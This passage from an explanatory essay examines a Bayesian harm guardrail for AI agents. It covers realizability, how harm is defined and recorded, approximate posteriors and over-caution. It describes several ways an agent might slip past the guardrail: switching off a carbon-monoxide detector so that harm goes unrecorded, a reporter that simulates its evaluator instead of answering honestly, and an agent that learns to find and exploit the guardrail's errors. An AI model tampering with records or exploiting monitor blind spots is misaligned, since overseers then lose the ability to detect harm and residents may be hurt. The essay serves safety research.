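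The problem does not arise if all the hypotheses predict the same chosen variables, such as the boiler's pressure, and take everything else in the record as given. The other variables then cancel in Bayes' rule, as the agent's choices of action did, and the inverse weight of a hypothesis that is right about the pressure still cannot rise on average. Realizability then has to hold only for the pressure and harm. But a hypothesis has to be right about how the pressure depends on the whole recorded past, which may include things nobody thought to connect with the boiler.

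A hypothesis can also be deliberately vague. In *imprecise probability*, a field the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop, a belief may be a set of probability distributions. For example, one could believe that each toss of the coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, which may vary between tosses. This belief is true of a fair coin, unlike the two precise hypotheses in Remark B.1.

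Vague hypotheses are harder to test against data. For 100 tosses, the members of this set give likelihoods from $0.4^{100}$ to $0.6^{100}$, which differ by a factor of about $4\times10^{17}$. If the system scores the set by its best member, it will hardly ever rule the set out, since some member gave a probability of 0.6 to the actual outcome of every toss. If it uses the worst member, the set scores lower than almost any precise rival. A vague hypothesis also gives a range of harm probabilities, and a cautious guardrail has to use the top of that range.

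*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning that uses hypotheses of this kind. Each hypothesis is, roughly, a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members), and the agent judges its options by the worst expected result within the set. The theory has its own update rule, which tracks what the agent stood to gain in situations that did not occur, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with its earlier plans. Its performance guarantees require the true environment to lie inside one of the sets, but no hypothesis has to describe the world fully.

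This makes realizability much easier to satisfy, although somebody still has to choose sets wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to permit some actions. Bengio and colleagues use neither imprecise probability nor infra-Bayesianism, and their proofs would need changes to work with either.

### Is the guarantee circular?

An anonymous note on the forum LessWrong, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that realizability brings back the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. To establish it, a developer would have to verify that some hypothesis in the system describes the world correctly in all the detail that matters for harm. For a system used in open-ended settings, according to the note, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the guarantee. The note also claims that the bound has no approximately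 correct fallback if the assumption fails. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note under a rule against text written with language models, which has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

The claim about the fallback is too strong. The paper has a weak fallback for i.i.d. data, and a nearly true hypothesis can support the bound for a limited time.

The charge of circularity is partly right. Realizability does not assume that any action is safe, so the theorem isn't logically circular. Realizability is also less demanding than having a correct world model, because the developer need not know which hypothesis is true. The developer has to defend the assumption only once, whereas without the theorem they would need a separate argument for every action in every situation. The conditional guarantee at least makes clear what remains to be shown, which is that some hypothesis is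 right about harm and has enough prior weight for the chosen $\alpha$. The note says that it has not refuted the theorem and that further work is needed on the assumption.

But it is hard to see what evidence could establish that claim for a general-purpose agent. Observations can sometimes show that realizability is false. After 10,000 tosses of the fair coin, about 5,000 will be heads, which is 20 standard deviations from what either biased hypothesis predicts. Any routine check would show that both are wrong, and the system could stop and ask for help. In the boiler example, no check on the sensor readings would detect a problem, because the low-risk hypothesis predicts them perfectly. It is wrong only about purges, which the guardrail has been blocking.

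The argument for realizability therefore has to come from outside the data. An engineer who knows the physics of a boiler could list the ways it can fail and defend the list, but nobody knows how to write such a list for an agent that sends emails, runs code and moves money. The theorem in the 2026 Scientist AI design avoids this difficulty because its guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which leaves open how well the posterior matches the world.

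## How does the system know what counts as harm?

Even if the true hypothesis is in the collection, the guarantee limits only the probability that $H = 1$. Whether that protects anyone depends on what $H$ stands for, which Bengio and colleagues leave almost entirely open. Their method doesn't require developers to write down a safety constraint, but it does need a source of data that carries information about harm, and they leave how to build that source to future work.

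### Three ways to define the harm variable

Suppose the agent that runs the heating plant can also adjust the flue, which carries exhaust gas out of the building. Harm now means that a dangerous amount of carbon monoxide reaches the flats.

The simplest option is to observe harm directly. A detector in the flats writes every alarm to a log, and the log is part of the state that follows each action. $H = 1$ if there is a new entry. Each hypothesis predicts the log entries along with the rest of the state, so an unexpected alarm lowers the weight of the hypotheses under which the action was safe.

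Developers could instead fix a specification, a rule that gives the probability of harm for each possible next state $s'$. Each hypothesis $i$ predicts how likely the states are, and the two together give the harm probability:

$$P(H=1\mid x,i,D) = \sum_{s'} P_i(s'\mid x,D)\,P_{\text{harm}}(H=1\mid s')$$

Suppose the rule treats a gas concentration above 100 parts per million as certain harm, and one between 50 and 100 as harm with probability 0.2. If a hypothesis assigns these two outcomes probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, the probability of harm under that hypothesis is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The exploding bandit also had a fixed rule for harm, a limit on the reward.

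All the hypotheses share the rule, so taking the worst case over them does not protect against a mistake in it. If concentrations in the middle range really cause harm half the time, the correct probability of harm is 0.07. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would then wrongly allow the action, even if every hypothesis predicted the gas concentration perfectly.

The remaining option is to infer harm without observing it. Bengio and colleagues mention using a language model's knowledge of the world and of human preferences to judge which states are harmful, though perhaps unreliably. If a judgement is wrong, later data will not correct it, because they contain no observations of harm.

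The theorems hold in all three cases. Proposition 4.5 needs only that the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set, whatever $H$ means. If $H$ stands for an entry in the alarm log, the guardrail limits the probability of an entry. An agent could switch off the detector and block the flue with almost no chance of causing an entry, so the bound would be correct even while the residents were being poisoned.

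### Harm that occurs and harm that the log records

Bengio and colleagues analyse this problem with two hypotheses. Under $i_{\text{occ}}$, $H = 1$ when harm occurs. Under $i_{\text{rec}}$, $H = 1$ when the recording process registers harm. The two hypotheses agree about all other observations.

While the detector works, they also agree about the log. Each observation then multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them never moves:

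$$\frac{P(i_{\text{occ}}\mid D_t)}{P(i_{\text{rec}}\mid D_t)} = \frac{P(i_{\text{occ}})}{P(i_{\text{rec}})}$$

A million correct log entries would leave this ratio at its prior value. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes the same ambiguity in agents that learn from rewards. If people send a reward when they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

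If the detector fails, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose its battery is dead and a bird's nest blocks the flue. Given the other readings, $i_{\text{occ}}$ puts the probability of harm, and so of a log entry, at 0.9. It therefore assigns the empty log a probability of 0.1, while $i_{\text{rec}}$, which allows for the dead battery, assigns it nearly 1. The empty log shifts the odds about tenfold towards $i_{\text{rec}}$. If $i_{\text{occ}}$ started with three times the weight of $i_{\text{rec}}$, three such leaks leave it with about 0.3% of their combined weight, and it drops out of the plausible set at $\alpha = 0.01$.

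In the theorem's terms, $i_{\text{rec}}$ was always the true hypothesis, because it generates the observations. The guarantee still holds after the detector fails, but it applies only to recorded harm.

Under a less naive hypothesis, harm can occur without an entry if the detector is broken. This hypothesis would predict the empty log as well as $i_{\text{rec}}$ does, so detector failures would not count against it. However, the developers would have to stop treating the log entry as the value of $H$, and no amount of data would count in its favour either.

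### Preventing the first act of tampering

Until the recording process first fails, a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both hypotheses. By Proposition 4.2, the weight of $i_{\text{rec}}$ stays above $\delta$ times its prior weight with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because the ratio of the two weights is constant, the weight of $i_{\text{occ}}$ then stays above $\delta$ times its own prior weight. With prior weights of 0.03 for $i_{\text{occ}}$ and 0.01 for $i_{\text{rec}}$, and $\delta = 0.05$, any $\alpha$ below 0.0005 keeps both in the set with probability at least 0.95.

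The worst-case rule then uses the higher of the two harm probabilities. If the agent proposes to switch off the detector and block the flue in a single action, $i_{\text{rec}}$ predicts no entry, but $i_{\text{occ}}$ predicts poisoning, so the guardrail rejects the action.

Switching off the detector alone is a harder case because it poisons nobody. The guardrail rejects it only if $i_{\text{occ}}$ counts tampering with the record as harm, which Bengio and colleagues state as an explicit condition. Otherwise it may allow the agent to switch off the detector. It would still reject a later attempt to block the flue, since no harm has gone unrecorded yet and the ratio hasn't changed. But a leak from any other cause would now go unrecorded and start to push $i_{\text{occ}}$ out of the set.

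Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, used a similar argument to stop an agent from causing things that have never happened before. Their agent considers its most probable world-models, enough to cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor.

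For any event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the collection contains a model that is identical to the truth until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, the data cannot separate this model from the truth. If the model is among those the agent considers, the agent avoids $E$ or leaves the choice to the mentor. If the model has prior weight $w_E$, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

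$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

For a prior weight of one in 100,000 and a probability of 95%, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.9999995.

This works without anyone defining $E$, so it covers the first act of tampering even if the developers never thought of it. But it also covers the first time the agent fixes a leak. A guardrail with a broad enough collection behaves in much the same way, because some version of $i_{\text{occ}}$ will count tampering as harm, but other versions will count any other new event as harm.

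### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may well have worked out that the detector is broken. Getting it to report this is an instance of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts its developers cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake.

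A possible remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters fit those answers equally well. The *direct translator* reports the vault's state as the prediction model represents it, whereas the *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and so fits the training data better than the direct translator does. The two reporters correspond closely to $i_{\text{occ}}$ and $i_{\text{rec}}$, which the data also cannot separate until an error makes the wrong one fit better.

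In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They consider training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour and do not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates its evaluator even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

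They state that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. The first result shows only that dishonest generalisation is possible, not how often it happens. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the network, which they suggest as future work.

The worst-case rule partly addresses this problem. Training has to select one reporter, but a guardrail can keep both hypotheses and use the more pessimistic one without determining which is honest. I think this is the best argument for applying the rule to harm in particular.

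However, the hypothesis that tracks real harm only enters the plausible set if it has enough weight, and only the prior can provide that. Suppose its program is 100 bits longer than one that reads the log. Under the prior Bengio suggests, it has about $10^{-30}$ of the other program's weight, and correct log entries never change this ratio. An $\alpha$ small enough to include it would also include a vast number of other hypotheses.

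Someone also has to make sure that $H$ in the honest hypothesis matches what people mean by harm. The hypothesis may describe the flats in terms of molecules and blood chemistry, with no variable for "poisoned". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center (the group behind the diamond example) says the core difficulty is this mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

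The group later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers, unlike the human simulator's, depend on what is really happening in the vault. But a dishonest reporter could get the reward by picking randomly among the situations that fit the video, using the prediction model's internal state as the source of randomness.

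MacDermott, a co-author of the guardrail paper, thinks getting the harm estimates would probably require solving this problem. The guarantee therefore depends on an unsolved problem that its proofs do not address.

### Harm described in words

Developers could also describe harm in ordinary language and let the system work out what the description means. Bengio prefers this to having people label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit the labels. He suggests that the description could come from a democratic process or from a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would use everything people have written to consider all the plausible interpretations. The guardrail paper treats each interpretation as a formal random variable, and the posterior covers interpretations as well as facts.

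Suppose the instruction is not to harm the residents, and the agent proposes to turn off the heating for a winter night to carry out repairs. A narrow interpretation of harm counts only physical injury, while a broad one also counts serious discomfort.

| Interpretation | Weight | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Broad | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If these are separate hypotheses, the worst-case rule at $\alpha = 0.01$ uses 0.90 and rejects the action. In effect, it applies the strictest plausible interpretation of the instruction. But if a developer builds the ambiguity into a single hypothesis, that hypothesis gives the action the average harm probability, about 0.046, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the repairs. The developer's choice therefore determines whether a minority interpretation can block an action.

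Keeping the interpretations separate also divides the prior weight among them. If the correct account of the facts has a prior weight of 0.01 and the correct interpretation has a probability of 0.05 given that account, the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.0005. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ then has to be below 0.000025, a twentieth of the limit for the facts alone.

Written text can help narrow down the interpretations of "harm", since hypotheses about what people mean by the word also predict how they use it. But the text contains only what people have called harm, so it is again ambiguous whether "harm" means harm that occurs or harm that is recorded. The 2026 Scientist AI design tries to address this ambiguity by separating claims from facts.

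### Harm compared with what?

In all these examples, harm is an event that follows an action. Suppose opening the relief valve has a 10% chance of scalding an engineer, but the boiler otherwise has a 30% chance of bursting and injuring the engineer just as badly. As before, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would keep the valve shut.

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent not acted. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) builds on this definition, using causal models that assign a utility to each outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also uses such models, but adds a default utility as a standard for judging outcomes.

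Bengio and colleagues cite both groups' work but adopt neither definition. Their proofs hold for any event that either happens or does not, so $H$ could stand for the event that the engineer ends up worse off than if the valve had stayed shut.

It is hard to assign a probability to that event because it depends on what would have happened to the same engineer on the same occasion. If opening the valve scalds the engineer only on occasions when the boiler would otherwise have burst, the harm probability is zero. If the two dangers are independent, it is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and if they never coincide, it is 0.1. No record contains both outcomes for one occasion, so we cannot tell which case holds from the frequency of scaldings and bursts without further causal assumptions.

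Hypotheses that make all three assumptions may therefore remain plausible no matter how much data arrives. The worst-case rule would then use the harm probability of 0.1 and keep the valve shut, as it did under the simpler definition.

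## Does the guarantee survive an approximate posterior?

Every guarantee so far assumes exact posterior weights. A computer can calculate them in the exploding bandit because there are only 1,024 hypotheses. A guardrail for a general-purpose agent would have to use an *approximate posterior*, written $q$, a computable stand-in for the exact one. The guarantee can still hold, but only if $q$ never gives the true hypothesis far too little weight. The usual ways of training $q$ do little to prevent this error.

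### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all hypotheses. If the bandit had 300 features instead of ten, this sum would have about $2\times10^{90}$ terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A clever algorithm can sometimes avoid going through the terms one by one, but not always. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarises the standard results, which concern *Bayesian networks*. These describe a set of variables with a diagram showing which variables directly influence others and a table of probabilities for each variable. Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating exact conditional probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast. In 1993 Dagum and Luby proved that approximating the probabilities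 is also NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a fixed factor. Even an algorithm that uses random numbers and is allowed to fail occasionally cannot always approximate them quickly, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

A rough answer can be as hard to compute as an exact one. A typical puzzle in the family is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a given logical formula true. Let $n$ fair coins set the variables, and let $S$ be the event that the formula comes out true. If a solution exists, $S$ has a probability of at least $2^{-n}$, and otherwise zero. Add an independent event $B$ with probability $2^{-2n}$, and suppose we observe that $S$ or $B$ has happened. The probability of $S$ is then almost 1 if a solution exists and 0 if none does, so even an estimate that is off by 0.4 would be enough to solve the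 puzzle.

The same difficulty can arise for a guardrail, because one observation may make a previously very improbable hypothesis almost certain, and the computer has to find that hypothesis first.

These results are about the worst case, and real problems often have structure that makes them easier. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised algorithm for networks in which the probability of each outcome does not vary too much with the variables that influence it. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of nearly deterministic relationships, but a guardrail has to consider such relationships. For example, a jammed gauge shows a normal reading whatever the pressure, while a working gauge almost never shows one at high pressure. Simplifying the calculation may not help, since *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several of the simplifications people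 use in practice are no easier in theory.

### Sampling and amortized inference

*Monte Carlo* methods draw hypotheses at random, with probabilities close to their posterior weights, and estimate each hypothesis's weight by its share of the draws. In the most common version, Markov chain Monte Carlo, the computer starts from one hypothesis, then repeatedly proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it depending on the ratio of the two posterior weights. The sum over all hypotheses cancels in this ratio, so the computer never has to calculate it. However, the chain can take an extremely long time to get from one plausible hypothesis to another if everything in between fits the data badly.

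*Amortized inference* trains a neural network to estimate posteriors quickly, instead of computing them afresh for each query. For example, a developer can draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate data from it, train the network to recover the hypothesis from the data, and repeat this millions of times. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each answer takes only a run of the network. Bengio and colleagues consider this the plausible route to a working guardrail. They point to successes with causal diagrams and language models, and suggest combining the networks with Markov chains.

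### Where an approximate guardrail can fail

With exact calculations, the jammed gauge in the boiler example has a posterior weight of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.80, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.005$ rejects the action. An approximate guardrail could wrongly allow it in three ways:

- The posterior weight is wrong. If the network gives the jammed gauge a weight of 0.0001, it drops out of the plausible set.
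- The harm probability is wrong. If the network puts it at 0.03, the jammed gauge stays in the set but no longer blocks the action at a threshold of 0.05.
- The search misses the hypothesis. The network would give the right weight and harm probability for the jammed gauge, but the guardrail never asks about it, because its search has found only the other two hypotheses.

In *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks whether training the estimated posterior could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. An incomplete search of the plausible set has such a bias, because the highest harm probability it finds can be lower than the maximum over the whole set but never higher.

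### What would save the bound

Suppose $q$ always gives the true hypothesis at least a fraction $c$ of its exact weight:

$$q(i^*\mid D_t) \;\ge\; c\,P(i^*\mid D_t)$$

By Proposition 4.2, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the exact weight never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, so the approximate weight never falls below $c\,\delta P(i^*)$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than this last bound, the plausible set that the guardrail forms from $q$ then always contains the true hypothesis, because the running total of the approximate weights never exceeds 1.

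An error in the harm probability requires a second correction. Write $\hat h_i(x)$ for the estimated harm probability under hypothesis $i$, and suppose the estimate for the true hypothesis is never more than $e$ too low. If $\alpha < c\,\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for all $x$,

$$P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D_t) \;\le\; \max_{i\in I^{\alpha}_{q}} \hat h_i(x) + e,$$

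where $I^{\alpha}_{q}$ is the plausible set formed from $q$. To keep the true harm probability at or below $C$, the guardrail has to reject any action whose highest estimate exceeds $C-e$. This also assumes that the search finds the true hypothesis, or another one in the set with an estimate at least as high.

These conditions are weaker than general accuracy. The approximation can be badly wrong about false hypotheses without affecting safety, although it may then block more harmless actions. Giving the true hypothesis too much weight doesn't affect safety either. But nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so a developer would have to establish the conditions for every hypothesis that might be true.

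In the bandit, a 95% guarantee already needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. If $q$ could give the true hypothesis as little as a tenth of its exact weight, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.000005. The earlier calculation for 25 pulls used a threshold of 0.001, so the harm estimates would need errors below 0.001, even for hypotheses that hardly ever came up in training.

Researchers usually measure an approximation by its overall distance from the exact posterior, which can be small even when one small weight is badly wrong. One common measure is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and the exact posterior give to any set of hypotheses. If the total variation is $\varepsilon$, the approximate weight of the true hypothesis may be lower than the exact one by $\varepsilon$, so $\alpha$ has to be below $\delta P(i^*)-\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\delta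 P(i^*)$, again about 0.00005 in the bandit, no positive $\alpha$ is safe. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 would be excellent for most purposes, but it is 20 times too large here. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about $10^{-8}$.

If more computing power shrinks the total variation towards zero, as Bengio expects, the guarantee will eventually hold again. But the accuracy required depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which a developer would not know, so they could not tell how much computing power was enough.

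An approximation error of $\varepsilon$ in total variation changes the posterior average by at most $\varepsilon$, because harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an approximation moves 0.006 of weight from the jammed gauge to the accurate one, leaving the jammed gauge with 0.004. The average harm probability falls from about 0.011 to 0.006. But at $\alpha = 0.005$ the jammed gauge is no longer in the plausible set, so the worst-case harm probability falls from 0.80 to 0.02. The worst-case rule can protect against a mistaken prior, but it is much more sensitive than the average to small errors near the cutoff.

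### Why training tends to lose rare hypotheses

*Variational* methods, a large family of approximations, fit $q$ by minimising a relative entropy. They usually take it in the "reverse" direction, where the average is over $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q(i)\,\ln\frac{q(i)}{P(i\mid D)}$$

Suppose $q$ is exact except that it leaves out one hypothesis of weight $p$ and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. Each remaining weight is too high by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, so every logarithm in the sum equals $-\ln(1-p)$, and so does the relative entropy. For small $p$ this is roughly $p$.

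Dropping a hypothesis of weight 0.00005 therefore raises the loss by about 0.00005 nats, and dropping the jammed-gauge hypothesis raises it by 0.01. For comparison, a single toss in the earlier coin example provided 0.02 nats of evidence on average. A network of limited size can reduce its loss more by improving almost anything else. The increase in loss depends only on the missing hypothesis's posterior weight, not on the harm it predicts. If training also draws its examples from $q$, it can't restore a hypothesis that $q$ never proposes, because that hypothesis never appears in the examples.

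A low loss in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q)$, is also poor evidence about $c$. Training on simulated data, as described above, minimises this divergence averaged over the simulated data sets. The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives zero to any hypothesis with positive weight, but cutting a weight of 0.00005 to a hundredth of its value adds only about 0.0002 nats. A network could be within 0.01 nats of the exact posterior and still give this hypothesis about $10^{-87}$ of its proper weight.

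Training can also lose more substantial hypotheses. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) describes *mode collapse*, a well-known failure of methods that minimise the reverse relative entropy. The exact posterior may have several modes, meaning separate regions where hypotheses fit well. Even if $q$ is flexible enough to represent them all, training often ends with $q$ covering only a few. The paper lists possible remedies, such as terms that push the samples apart, but leaves testing whether they help amortized inference to future work.

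Methods such as calibration checks on simulated data and reweighting of sampled hypotheses can estimate or correct posterior error. But calibration checks measure average accuracy, and reweighting adjusts only hypotheses already found, so neither provides the lower bound on each hypothesis's weight that the guarantee needs.

### Searching for a cautious hypothesis

A guardrail can avoid underestimating posterior weights if it keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and can calculate the prior weight and likelihood of each one. It multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products on the list. This sum cannot exceed the sum over all hypotheses, so every listed hypothesis gets at least its exact posterior weight, and $c$ is at least 1. The guarantee then depends on whether the true hypothesis is on the list.

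The simplest way to build the list is to sample from the posterior. The chance that $n$ independent draws all miss a hypothesis of weight $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, so finding it with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ draws. For a weight of 0.00005, this is 60,000 draws. Checking all 1,024 hypotheses in the bandit would be far quicker, but a large collection can't be checked in full, and a weight of $10^{-8}$ would take 300 million draws. The 5% chance of a miss also adds to the failure probability. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, noted that probabilities close to zero are a particular problem for sampling algorithms.

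Most of these draws go to hypotheses under which the action is safe. The remedy is to tilt the sampling towards the harmful ones. Write $h_i$ for the harm probability under hypothesis $i$ and $\bar h$ for the posterior average. If the computer draws each hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight times its harm probability, then hypothesis $i$ receives a share of

$$\frac{P(i\mid D)\,h_i}{\bar h}.$$

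In the boiler example, the jammed gauge's share rises from 1% to 75%, so three draws, instead of about 300, are enough to find it with 95% confidence. The improvement is greatest when the average is low, which is when the action looks safest.

Bengio and colleagues suggest going further by sampling at a low or gradually falling *temperature*, a technique from optimisation that increasingly concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring candidates. At a temperature close to zero, sampling by the product of weight and harm probability almost always returns the hypothesis with the largest product. The product rule uses this hypothesis, which may not be the most pessimistic one in the plausible set.

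A stronger tilt can instead emphasise harm alone, for instance by drawing each hypothesis with probability proportional to $P(i\mid D)\,e^{\beta h_i}$, where a larger $\beta$ favours harmful hypotheses more. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.00005 and a harm probability of 0.5, and almost all the remaining weight is on hypotheses with a harm probability of 0.01. Suppose also that there are a million far-fetched hypotheses, each with a weight of $10^{-12}$ and a harm probability of 1.

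| Tilt $\beta$ | Share of draws that find the true hypothesis | Draws needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 60,000 |
| 10 | 0.65% | 460 |
| 14 | 2.3% | 130 |
| 20 | 0.23% | 1,300 |
| 30 | 0.0015% | 200,000 |

A moderate tilt reduces the work by a factor of several hundred, but a strong one makes the search slower than no tilt at all. Under a strong tilt, nearly all the draws go to the far-fetched hypotheses, which the guardrail must discard because their weights are too low for the plausible set. The best value of $\beta$ depends on weights and harm probabilities that the search is supposed to discover. Raising $\beta$ gradually and keeping every candidate would avoid the need to choose one value.

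The table also assumes that the computer can draw exactly from the tilted distribution, which may be as hard as drawing from the original posterior. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that even finding the single most probable explanation is NP-hard in general. A neural network could learn to propose harmful hypotheses but also learn to overlook some of them. Because the tilt depends on the action, each new action the agent proposes requires either a new search or a network that generalises to it.

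If the search finds a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, the guardrail can check the hypothesis's weight and the probability of harm it predicts, then reject the action. Finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the search was likely to find such a hypothesis if one existed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone.

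### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model could propose the hypotheses, since it has learned much of what people know about how things go wrong. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) does something similar for data analysis. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, the language model writes several formal probabilistic models, and the method weights each one by how well it explains the data.

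Sampling directly from the posterior over models is intractable, so the language model writes the candidates before the method takes account of the data. Suppose the language model would write the correct model of a boiler once in a thousand attempts. A sample of 100 candidates then has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even data that strongly favour the missing model cannot add it, because data only change the weights of the candidates already written. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that the method inherits the assumption that one of the sampled candidates is adequate. For a guardrail, this would be a much stronger form of realizability, because the true hypothesis would have to be in a small sample and not just somewhere in the whole collection of hypotheses.

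The weights are approximate too. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) explains that the exact likelihood of a candidate is intractable, because it requires averaging over all the values of the candidate's unknown quantities. The implementation uses a bound on the log-likelihood instead. If this is a lower bound that is 5 nats too low for the true hypothesis but exact for its rivals, the true hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of about 150 relative to theirs. As the title indicates, the results can also depend on which variables the language model uses to express the same model.

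The same paper also discusses the objection that a language model tends to express some hypotheses in many different forms, which gives them a larger share of the draws. It argues that the sampling is still correct if one accepts the language model's tendencies as the prior. This would matter more for a guardrail, because every repeated version of a familiar hypothesis uses up a draw that might have produced a rare and dangerous one.

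These are reasons to expect poor coverage of rare hypotheses, but they do not give a value of $c$. A developer would have to measure coverage for the specific guardrail, for instance by planting known rare hazards in simulated data and counting how many the system finds. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of hazard that somebody thought to plant.

### An agent that searches for errors

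The number of harmful actions an agent tries matters a lot when the posterior is approximate. When the posterior is exact, the guarantee covers all of them at once, so the agent gains nothing by trying many.

Suppose an agent can choose among a million actions, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrail mistakenly allows one in a thousand of the harmful ones. An agent that proposed actions at random would get a harmful action approved about once in 100,000 proposals. But suppose the harmful actions are also the most rewarding, as in the exploding bandit, and the agent proposes actions from most to least rewarding until one passes. The guardrail's error rate is the same, but the first action it approves is certain to be one of the ten harmful actions it allows, after about 900 rejections on average.

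Selecting for reward is enough to cause this, even if the agent knows nothing about the guardrail and doesn't intend to deceive it. If the agent draws $n$ random candidates and carries out the most rewarding one that passes, the chance of a harmful action is at most $n$ times the rate for a single random proposal. In this example, the chance is nearly that high while $n$ is small. It is about 1% for 1,000 candidates and 63% for 100,000.

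The bandit simulation shows a similar pattern. When $\alpha$ was large, the plausible set contained only a few leading hypotheses, much as it would if an approximate posterior had lost the others. The bound still held more often than the theorem required, but this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions whose true harm probability was 0.5, Bengio and colleagues found that the guardrail usually underestimated the harm. In this bandit, an arm's harm probability rises with its mean reward, so an agent that seeks reward would favour dangerous arms over the safer ones on which the guardrail does well.

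The agent could also learn where the errors are if it trains with the guardrail in place and approved actions earn reward, because every proposal during training is another chance to find one. Limiting the agent to ten proposals per decision after release would do little if it had already made a million in training. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and note that neural networks are vulnerable to *adversarial attacks*, inputs designed to make them fail.

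*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that its system's estimates converge on the posterior for the queries it typically receives in use. The paper allows for overconfident errors on rare queries and leaves adversarial queries out of scope. If an agent's proposals determine the queries, however, an error that the agent has learned to exploit is no longer rare. Retraining the system on those queries would correct that error, but the agent could then learn to exploit others.

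For the remaining approximation error, they recommend adding a safety margin to the threshold and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. A margin can absorb a small error in an average harm probability, but it does not help the worst-case rule if the search has missed the jammed-gauge hypothesis. The guardrail then computes a highest harm probability of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.80, and a margin large enough to cover that gap would block every action.

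## How much useful action does the rule block?

Even with an exact posterior, the worst-case rule can permanently block a harmless action if the only way to learn that it is harmless is to take it.

Suppose the heating plant has a bypass valve that nobody has ever opened, and that opening it is harmless. Consider a hypothesis identical to the true one except that, under it, opening the valve bursts the boiler. Such a hypothesis is *alarmist*. As long as the valve stays shut, no observation changes the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights. If the alarmist hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the true one's weight, it still has a thousandth after a million days of readings. At $\alpha = 0.0005$ it can therefore stay in the plausible set forever, in which case the guardrail rejects every proposal to open the valve.

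Opening the valve once would refute the copy, but the guardrail prevents that. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as their first open problem. They note that simple hypotheses may fit an arbitrarily large data set and still wrongly predict harm, and ask whether anyone can bound how much this hampers the agent.

### How elaborate an alarm can be

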